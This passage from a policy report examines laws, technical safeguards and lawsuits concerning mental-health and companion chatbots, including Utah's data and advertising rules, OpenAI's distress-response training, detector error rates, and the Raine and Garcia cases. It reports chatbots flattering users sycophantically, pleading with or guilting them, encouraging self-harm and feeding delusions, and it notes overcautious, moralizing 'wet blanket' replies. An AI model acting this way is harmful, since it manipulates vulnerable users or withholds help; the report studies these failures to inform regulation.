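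Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont have since passed laws on mental-health chatbots. According to Tobey and colleagues, these laws, like those in Nevada, Utah and Illinois, restrict what bots designed or presented for mental health may claim to be. Several companion chatbot laws contain similar restrictions. Colorado's also covers claims to be a dietitian or a lawyer. Connecticut generally prohibits offering minors a companion bot that is foreseeably capable of "offering mental health services".

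### Allowing therapy chatbots with limits on data and advertising

Utah permits mental-health chatbots but regulates the companies that supply them. These companies must tell users that they are talking to AI before they start, again if they return after more than a week, and whenever they ask. The companies may not sell what users write or share it with third parties, with limited exceptions, such as passing it to a health provider with the user's consent.

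The advertising rules are more relevant to manipulation. A chatbot may mention a product only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The company may not use a user's messages to choose which products to advertise or how to present them. If a user says she hasn't slept since her divorce, the company can't respond with an advertisement for sleeping aids. But it can use her message to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself. This is a serious gap, because the company could offer her unlimited sessions on the night she feels worst.

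Most other limits on therapy data come from general law. In 2023 the FTC ordered BetterHelp, which connects people with human therapists online, to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health data with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private. The case depended partly on that promise, so it offers less protection against a company that openly reserves the right to use conversations for advertising. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) proposes a simpler rule that would prohibit all chatbot companies from using people's data for advertising or targeting. This seems right for therapy, because patients who withhold information to protect their privacy make their treatment less effective.

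### Approval as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. The agency's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had yet authorized. They considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then versions available without a prescription. The committee only advises the FDA, so its meeting imposed no duties on companies.

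Approval is the only one of these options in which a regulator would check whether a chatbot works. The regulator could require a proper trial, a warning about who should not use the product and monitoring after its release. However, a trial tests one version of a chatbot, and companies often change the underlying model. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes, but an apparently routine change can alter how a chatbot responds to vulnerable people, as the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o sycophantic showed.

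A company can also avoid the process by carefully wording how it describes its product. The FDA generally leaves low-risk "wellness" products alone, so an app that promises to relieve stress may escape rules that would apply if it promised to treat anxiety. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, likewise considers both the maker's stated purpose and what the software does.

### People who use ordinary chatbots for therapy

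Most of these rules depend on what a company designs or sells its chatbot for, which may differ from how people use it. JCOTS cites a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute in which about a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In an American Psychological Association survey, 35% of psychologists said they had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional.

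Suppose the tired commuter has felt low for months and can't see a therapist until March. She asks a general chatbot to take her through cognitive behavioural therapy every evening, and it does. The company that runs the chatbot has never described it as a therapist.

| Approach | App sold as a treatment for depression | Bot called "Licensed CBT Therapist" | The commuter's general chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
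| Illinois | Banned | Probably banned | Unclear |
| Nevada | Banned | Banned | Probably not covered unless it claims to provide professional care |
| Utah | Allowed with duties | Allowed with duties, but the false claim may break other laws | Covered only if a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy |
| Medical device approval | Required | Depends on the maker's intended purpose | Probably not required |

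How Illinois law applies is unclear. The Act defines therapy as a service "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and the state could argue that the chatbot does this. The company would reply that it provides a general tool, and might rely on the exemption for self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Either way, the Act's confidentiality rule wouldn't help the commuter, because it covers only what people tell a licensed professional.

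A disclaimer wouldn't change much either. Oduro reports that the chatbot users her organization interviewed already knew they weren't talking to a human and still found the conversations comforting. A chatbot could tell the commuter that it isn't a therapist and then continue with the next exercise.

The general chatbot may help her about as much as a specialized one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to an AI therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. On one of two depression scales, the app did better than nothing by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on the other scale or on anxiety. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two chatbots, and it excluded people receiving psychiatric treatment.

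Some evidence favours specialized products. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *GenAI-DBT* that students kept up their mindfulness practice in 71.4% of weeks with a purpose-built chatbot, compared with 42.3% with a general one. However, the study had only 45 participants in three groups and did not establish any clinical benefit.

Lawmakers could close part of the gap by basing duties on the conversation instead of the product. For example, Utah's limits on data and advertising could apply whenever someone asks any chatbot for help with a mental health problem. OpenAI has already promised not to show advertisements near conversations about mental health, so it must have some way of recognizing them. Extending the Illinois ban in the same way would be a mistake, because a general chatbot would have to refuse to discuss a user's despair even when nobody else is available.

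### Access and harm

The main argument for allowing therapy chatbots is that many people would otherwise get no treatment. Only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, according to figures that Moore and colleagues cite. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer countries, get minimally adequate treatment. Waits for mental health services average more than three months.

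This argument makes the trials more relevant than critics sometimes allow. A waiting list is a poor comparison for judging whether a chatbot can replace a therapist, but the right one for somebody who is on a waiting list. For that person, the average benefit of 0.21 standard deviations would be a little over one point on the 27-point depression scale, judging by the spread of scores in the Therabot trial. That is small, but may be worth having if the chatbot is cheap and safe.

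The argument that chatbots cause harm concerns different people, and often different products, from those in the trials. The trials mostly studied people with mild or moderate problems over a few weeks, and the most successful ones used specialized chatbots. The reports of delusions come largely from people who talked to general chatbots at great length. A chatbot may help someone with mild depression a little and greatly harm someone developing psychosis, so an average across both would not describe either person's experience. Nobody yet knows how many people are in each group.

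A ban on therapy apps doesn't provide anyone with a therapist, so the commuter will probably keep talking to the general chatbot, with less supervision than a specialized app might have had. Supporters of a ban can reply that cheap chatbots would give insurers and governments an excuse not to pay for human care, and that people who feel slightly better may put off treatment they need. Those fears are reasonable, but they are a better argument for protecting access to human therapists than for banning a supervised chatbot for people waiting to see one.

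Supervision would be expensive but perhaps affordable. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each. If a million people used a similar chatbot for eight weeks and each reply took ten seconds to check, checking them all would take about 720,000 hours, or about 2,260 people working full time for those eight weeks. Each supervisor would cover about 440 patients, many times more than a therapist could treat in person.

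## Building technical safeguards

Having people check every reply may be affordable for a therapy app, but not for a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The chatbot's developer has to build most of the protection into the software, from how the developer trains the model to how the system works out which users are children. Most of the published evidence is about the model's replies, and most of it comes from developers.

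### Training without rewarding approval or time

Tuning a model on users' approval can teach it to manipulate them, so the first safeguard is to leave thumbs-up ratings and time spent out of the reward. Developers can instead reward accuracy, or ask users a week later whether the advice helped. Delayed ratings are imperfect because users who never discover that the advice misled them will still rate it highly.

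*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a chatbot platform in which giving the chatbot a "relational persona" increased the number of sessions by about 7% and the total time people spent by about 11%. More use isn't necessarily harmful, but the result suggests that a company that optimized for either number would end up with the more relationship-like chatbot, even if nobody there wanted users to become dependent on it.

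Developers also have to apply this safeguard to product experiments, because changing the training is not enough if they still choose between versions by how long people use them.

Developers can also overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. A developer that tests only for sycophancy may therefore favour needlessly unpleasant models.

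### Rules for what the chatbot says

Developers can also train a model not to use guilt, flattery or claims of feeling. Some of this behaviour is easy to write a rule against. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions recalled chatbots that claimed to need them or made love conditional on the user's investment. One constantly asked a woman to reassure it that she loved it. Other cases are harder. When another woman's parents didn't want her to go to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A friend might say the same, and the remark would isolate her only if the companion kept taking her side against her family.

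In October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, replies to people in distress. With support from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them to train the model. In one example, a user says he prefers talking to AI over real people. The model replies that it is glad he enjoys their conversations but is there to add to the good things people give him, not to replace them.

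OpenAI measured the results in three ways. "Emotional reliance" is its term for unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, which is close to emotional dependence.

| Subject | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August and October versions | Estimated fall in bad replies in real use | Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 65% | 39% |
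| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 80% | 42% |

The automated tests show the largest improvement for psychosis and emotional reliance, but they are also the least independent. Language models did the grading, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and OpenAI used the same guides to train and judge the chatbot. The scores therefore partly measure how well the chatbot learned OpenAI's criteria.

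The clinicians saw a smaller improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already said was worse than GPT-5 in mental health emergencies. They belonged to a network OpenAI had assembled and agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Both the clinicians and the automated graders judged difficult conversations, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT fails an ordinary user.

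Later models have not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests), describes long conversations in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. On self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate of bad replies tripled. On emotional reliance, the share of acceptable replies fell from 98.9% to 96.1%, which OpenAI considers largely comparable.

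OpenAI released the model and reported no increase in bad replies in experiments with real users. That is only partly reassuring, because very few messages concern self-harm and an experiment would have to be very large to detect a change. Small failure rates also add up over a conversation. If 3.9% of replies are bad and the failures are independent, someone who receives 20 replies has a 55% chance of getting at least one bad one.

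OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the company's tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance and self-harm.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Changing the prompt is quick, but it doesn't protect people who use the same models through another company's app unless that company writes similar instructions.

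New behaviour rules can hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes a post by an isolated person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made it colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved for it despite always knowing it wasn't human, and stopped using it. A developer could reduce the shock by announcing such changes in advance and introducing them gradually, but this would leave the harmful behaviour in place for longer.

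Training never removes every bad reply, so a developer can add software that checks what the chatbot writes. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) compares several detectors for risky chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to have a body. When people checked the replies flagged by simple classifiers, about two thirds of the flags were correct. A language model acting as judge was right 88.4% of the time. The best method used the language model to confirm a classifier's flags and was right 96.6% of the time. On a broad sample of ordinary conversations, it also needed 97.1% fewer calls to the language model than having the model judge everything.

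The researchers reviewed only flagged replies, so these figures don't show how much the detectors missed. But the approach helps protect privacy, because the software checks the chatbot's replies for pleading or claims of suffering, and the company doesn't have to label the user as lonely or ill.

### Keeping emotional data away from advertising

A company that does record users' emotions can store mood scores and crisis flags separately and block its advertising and ranking systems from reading them. The ranking system chooses the posts, characters or suggestions that users see. Oduro also wants companies to ask for consent again whenever a change in the company or its product expands how it uses people's data.

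There is little public evidence about how well such separation works. Withholding a "distressed" label does little if the advertising system can still read "I can't stop crying". Even without the text, a system trained on past purchases might detect that people who send short messages at 3 a.m. are more likely to buy.

An auditor can test for this by sending calm and distraught versions of the same request and comparing the advertisements, as when checking a chatbot's replies for emotion inference. The auditor should also check the access logs, because the company may be using the data for something the test doesn't cover.

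### Limiting memory without losing a warning

Companies can switch off a chatbot's memory between conversations, delete it after a few days or restrict what it contains. These limits are meant to weaken attachment, since continuity is part of what makes a chatbot feel like a companion. The user who grieved over the update had become attached partly because of the chatbot's continuity and personalization.

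However, when a chatbot forgets, some users remind it of their shared history. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user complained, "I kept providing reminders, but the character continued to forget." Rebuilding that history became a kind of emotional work, and people may become more attached to something they have to look after. This evidence comes from users' own accounts rather than experiments, so it is uncertain how much forgetting weakens attachment.

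The more serious problem is that a chatbot without memory can miss signs of suicide risk. Suppose a woman writes on Monday that she sees no reason to go on, and on Tuesday opens a new conversation and asks for help finding a home for her dog. The second request is alarming only in light of the first, so a chatbot with no record of Monday's conversation will treat it as routine and help her write the advertisement.

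OpenAI uses safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a separate model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says the company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalization. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so 39% could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to about 28%.

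OpenAI also scored the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a user as suicidal in later conversations without the user knowing why.

Safety summaries may offer a workable compromise. A companion could forget that the woman loves jazz and quarrelled with her sister, while a separate safety system kept a note for a couple of weeks that she had talked about dying. This would give the companion less material for simulating intimacy without losing the warning. But the company would be deleting the harmless details and keeping the most sensitive one, so it would need to restrict who could read the note and make sure it expired.

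### Detecting distress and getting help

A distress detector scores messages for signs such as suicidal intent and triggers a response when the score passes a threshold. The chatbot might reply more carefully or show a helpline number, or the company might ask a human reviewer to read the conversation.

Most alerts from a detector for acute distress will be false alarms, as with a detector for emotional dependence. If 0.15% of a million users are in acute distress, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will produce 1,425 correct alerts and 19,970 false ones.

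- People in acute distress: 1,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,500
- People it finds: 1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425
- People it misses: 75
- People it flags by mistake: 998,500 × 0.02 = 19,970
- Share of alerts that are right: 1,425 / 21,395 = 6.7%, or about one in fifteen

OpenAI acknowledges the same problem and says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. A company can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, which misses more people in distress, or by having humans check the alerts. The table compares these options. It assumes that the stricter detector catches 70% of people in distress and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, and that reviewers confirm 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the mistaken ones.

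| | Original detector | Stricter detector | Original detector and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| People correctly identified | 1,425 | 1,050 | 1,283 |
| People wrongly identified | 19,970 | 999 | 999 |
| People missed | 75 | 450 | 217 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 7% | 51% | 56% |

Human review does best in this example, but it takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes per alert, checking all 21,395 would take about 3,570 hours, or a week's work for roughly 90 people. For 800 million users, it would take more than 70,000 people a week.

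A false alarm does little harm if it only shows someone a helpline number, although people who see the number too often may start to ignore it. Wrongly telling someone's sister that he may be suicidal is much more serious, so alerts to relatives would need to be correct far more often than one time in fifteen.

OpenAI introduced an optional feature of this kind in May 2026. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can nominate another adult, who has to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the contact a brief notice, which includes no details of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

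ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature protects only people who have set it up, and many have never heard of it. A producer working on NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked ChatGPT about it by voice, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations. The company also said it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

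Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her focus groups who had experienced suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. They may therefore be reluctant to name anyone if ChatGPT first suggests it during a crisis.

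Calling the police requires even more certainty. With the original detector, 14 out of 15 visits would be to people who weren't in acute distress, and an unexpected visit from armed officers can be frightening or dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It does notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it might be reasonable to call the authorities if a young person is seriously discussing suicide and the company can't reach the parents, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. OpenAI had no written policy on this then.

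Every user loses some privacy, because the software has to scan a million people's messages to find 1,425. With human review, strangers would also read the conversations of almost 20,000 people who were not in acute distress. Some users would stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew this, including some of the people the detector is meant to find. A company can limit the damage by letting the chatbot respond to most alerts and sending only the most serious ones to reviewers.

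A detector's true error rates are also difficult to know. Stamatis and Hull (2026), who work for the mental health chatbot company Slingshot AI, point out that safety tests mostly use small sets of simulated messages, and that nobody knows how closely these resemble what real users write. They therefore audited more than 20,000 real conversations with their company's chatbot. An independent audit would be more convincing, but outsiders would need access to very private conversations.

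### Reminders and breaks

Several of the companion chatbot laws require regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human. The theory is that people will become less attached if they remember that it can't feel anything.

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper published in February 2026, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes. They note that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to increase closeness. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment. It could also make isolated people feel lonelier by reminding them that their only source of support isn't a person. The researchers fear that, in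 the worst case, it could encourage someone to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot. They cite a young person whose final message before suicide expressed a wish to do this.

This argument draws on related research rather than a trial of reminders, so it doesn't show how often reminders backfire. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give it some indirect support, since telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce the reply's influence on them. A reminder is more likely to help someone who is confused, such as a user who has begun to believe the chatbot is conscious.

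Researchers also disagree about timing. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, and Oduro wants disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to cause distress in these conversations. A trial could settle much of this disagreement by randomly assigning users of AI companions to different reminder schedules for a month and measuring their loneliness and attachment. It would need a way to stop the reminders for anyone who became distressed.

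The content of the message may matter too. Frei and Sparzynski favour explaining that a companion is a statistical model that cannot feel love, which tells users more than "I am not human". *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes notifying people when a conversation shifts from help with a task to emotional support. This would be most useful to someone who opened a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and ended up discussing her divorce, because she wasn't looking for a companion.

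Break prompts aim to reduce the time people spend using a chatbot, rather than its influence on their beliefs. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists designs from earlier research on various kinds of software, including a message after 20 minutes that asks whether to exit or continue, a screen that gradually fades, and a breathing exercise before an app opens. Most of the evidence comes from products other than chatbots. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of short-video apps, warns that users may respond to a prompt at first but ignore it once the novelty fades. It also found that 13.7% of consecutive sessions resumed within five minutes, so closing an app doesn't always mean taking a break.

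A chatbot's break prompt might interrupt someone who is describing suicidal thoughts. The developer should connect the break timer to the distress detector, so that the chatbot offers help before it suggests a break.

### Estimating age

Many of these safeguards are stricter for children, so companies have to know which users are children. Users can easily evade a request for their date of birth, as the tests of Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI showed. Companies can also check identity documents, estimate age from a photo of the user's face, accept an age signal from the device or predict age from how someone uses the product. OpenAI applies its protections for teenagers when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The model then refuses romantic roleplay and avoids presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

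OpenAI's scores for under-18s measure how the model treats users once these protections are on, but not how often it correctly identifies users who are under 18. A model could score 99% and still leave most of its teenage users without the protections.

False alarms are less of a problem when detecting minors than when detecting distress, because children are much more common than people in acute crisis. Suppose 10% of a million users are under 18, and the software recognizes 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for children. It would give the children's version to 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. Two thirds of the people given the children's version would be minors.

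The mistakes would probably affect some people more than others. Software that estimates age from the topics people discuss may misjudge a teacher who often asks about homework, or a 16-year-old who writes like an adult. It can also fail when a child borrows a parent's account. Adults can usually correct an error by proving their age, but they have to give a document or photo to a service with which they may have discussed their marriage or health. A child mistaken for an adult has no reason to correct the error, so the company should apply the strongest protections, such as those against pleading with users and encouraging self-harm, to everyone.

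## Proving a violation and enforcing the rules

A company can promise that its chatbot won't plead with users and then quietly drop the safeguard, so outsiders need to be able to prove a violation. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found after a trial that a chatbot company emotionally manipulated a user. The best-known fine on a companion app was for how it handled personal data.

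### What an enforcer has to show

A companion app might plead with a man every night until he is isolated, sleepless and depressed. In the most demanding cases, an enforcer has to prove the practice, its effect on his behaviour, the harm, and the link between them. Some laws also require evidence of what the company knew or intended.

| What to show | Records that help | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
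| The app pleaded with him | Full conversation logs, the system prompt, the model version | A screenshot may omit the messages that provoked the reply |
| The pleas changed what he did | Company experiments comparing farewells with and without pleas | An average effect may not apply to him |
| He suffered harm | Medical records, hours of use at night, testimony from friends | He may already have been getting worse |
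| The pleas caused the harm | A timeline of his use and health, trials that removed the pleas | Product experiments rarely last long enough |
| The company knew or intended it | Engagement targets, training choices, complaints, staff emails | Behaviour learned in training may leave no instruction |

Proving a violation of the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires evidence for each of the first four rows, although the harm need only be likely. A law that forbids pleading with users who say goodbye requires evidence only for the first row. In a deception case, the enforcer compares the company's public claims with its internal records, so a memo about known dangers may be more useful evidence than many transcripts.

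Engagement targets are most useful as evidence when combined with other documents. If a team was told to lengthen the average session by 10% and released clingy farewells after an experiment showed that they lengthened sessions, the target and the experiment together are strong evidence of purpose. The June 2026 version of California's SB 1119 would have made such evidence directly relevant. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that version defined a sycophantic reply as one that validates users for the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Because the definition included "effect", a prosecutor could have relied on usage data if no record of a purpose existed.

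Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI shows the value and limits of transcripts as evidence. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that the state cites chats in which bots encouraged self-harm, but that it isn't clear how those chats came about. The company could argue that someone provoked the replies on purpose. The state also cites a March 2025 email telling the company's help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive and urged a user to commit suicide. That email is evidence that the company was warned, regardless of who wrote the prompts.

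### *Garcia* and product liability

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an exploitative relationship and encouraged his death. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

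In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to treat the app's output as speech at that early stage, but could have returned to the question later, so Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) slightly overstates the ruling when it says she rejected the free-speech argument. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not about the ideas expressed in its conversations.

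The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to emotional manipulation. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A message begging a boy to stay is expression, but the training that made such messages common is a design choice. The court didn't decide whether to treat such messages as expression or design.

The 2025 ruling didn't determine the facts either, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, settled in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts five settlements with families that month and treats them as establishing "concrete legal liability". But a settlement isn't a finding of liability, and other courts don't have to follow the 2025 ruling.

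### *Raine* and the later suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their 16-year-old son from his family and coached him towards suicide. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they accuse the company of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability requires only proof that a defect caused harm, whereas negligence requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI blames misuse of ChatGPT and also relies on limits to its liability.

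A California judge brought *Raine* and similar cases together on 3 February 2026 in the Superior Court's order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at twelve. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one court manage the shared questions, but each family still has to prove its own case. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

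Many of the people in these cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes a motion covering eight of them. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of those people would have been too old for the protections that most companion chatbot laws reserve for minors.

A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a parallel case in state court would not resolve all the claims. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

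The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation, which is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida sued in June, and Texas has also sued. The claims in all these cases are still unproven.

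A state that accuses OpenAI of false advertising has to show that the company's safety claims were misleading and mattered to consumers, but unlike the families, it may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. But a company could avoid this kind of liability by promising less, without making its chatbot less manipulative.

### Kentucky's suit and the Character.AI bankruptcy

Kentucky became the first state to sue Character Technologies when it filed a complaint against the company and its founders on 8 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) lists five counts, including deceptive claims of safety, unfair use of children's data and unjust enrichment. The complaint alleges that the product encourages "psychological manipulation", but none of the counts relies on a law against manipulation itself. Kentucky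 is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, the company's profits and an order to stop the alleged conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled on the allegations.

Character.AI may be unable to pay much. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and also cites high development costs as a cause. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. At $2,000 each, 10,000 violations would use up that sum.

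Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company. States can usually keep enforcing the law, but they have to wait with other creditors to collect money. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed selling its assets "free and clear" of claims and scheduled a court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. If the court approves those terms, a buyer could acquire the product without most of the liability for what the product did.

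The buyer of Character.AI might also acquire users' private chats about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) explains that forty attorneys general asked for protections in any sale for this reason. They also warned that a new owner could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors. Their filing only reserves the right to object, as *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes. A law that required companies to delete such conversations, or let users veto their transfer, would give regulators a stronger position than an objection in bankruptcy court.

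### Italy's fine on Replika

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company that makes Replika, €5 million in 2025. According to Mills, the authority cited inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and poor transparency about how the company used that data.

The authority could examine the sign-up page, the privacy notice and the company's legal justification without having to show that Replika had manipulated anyone, changed a decision or made a user ill. Data protection law is therefore the easiest existing law to use against a companion app, but it can fail to cover the conduct people object to most. A company that checked ages, explained its data use and had a valid legal basis for it could still make its chatbot plead with users every night.

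### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's September 2025 inquiry required seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. Their answers could contain the internal records an enforcer needs to prove a violation. But the agency doesn't appear to have published a report or brought a case as a result.

In January 2025, three advocacy organizations filed a 67-page complaint with the FTC against Luka over its Replika chatbot, alleging fake testimonials and manipulative sales tactics, Mills reports. Anyone can file a complaint with the FTC, and the agency has no duty to pursue it. No public enforcement action against Luka seems to have followed.

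The agency opened a broader investigation in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that it concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, but that officials had not described the conduct. The FTC issued subpoenas in October, which CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) connects to safety incidents. Unlike the 2025 inquiry, an investigation of this kind can lead directly to an enforcement case. Nothing made public so far suggests that this one focuses on emotional manipulation.

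### Who can punish a company, and how severely

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty or award |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, disclosure duties | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
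| Digital Services Act | The Commission for the largest platforms, otherwise national authorities | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU political advertising regulation | National authorities | 6% of annual income or worldwide turnover |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | The Commission for large cross-border cases, otherwise national authorities | 6% of worldwide turnover if the Commission acts |
| FTC Act | FTC | Usually no fine for a first breach of the general ban; civil penalties for breaking an order or rule |
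| California SB 243 | People injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119 (June 2026 version) | Public prosecutors; families for actual harm | $5,000 per negligent and $15,000 per intentional violation, per child; damages for families |
| New York's 2025 companion law | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| New York S9051B | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation |
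| Illinois therapy law | State professional regulator | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada and Utah mental health laws | State authorities | $15,000 and $2,500 per violation |
| China's interim measures | Cyberspace administration and other authorities | 200,000 yuan, plus suspension of the service |

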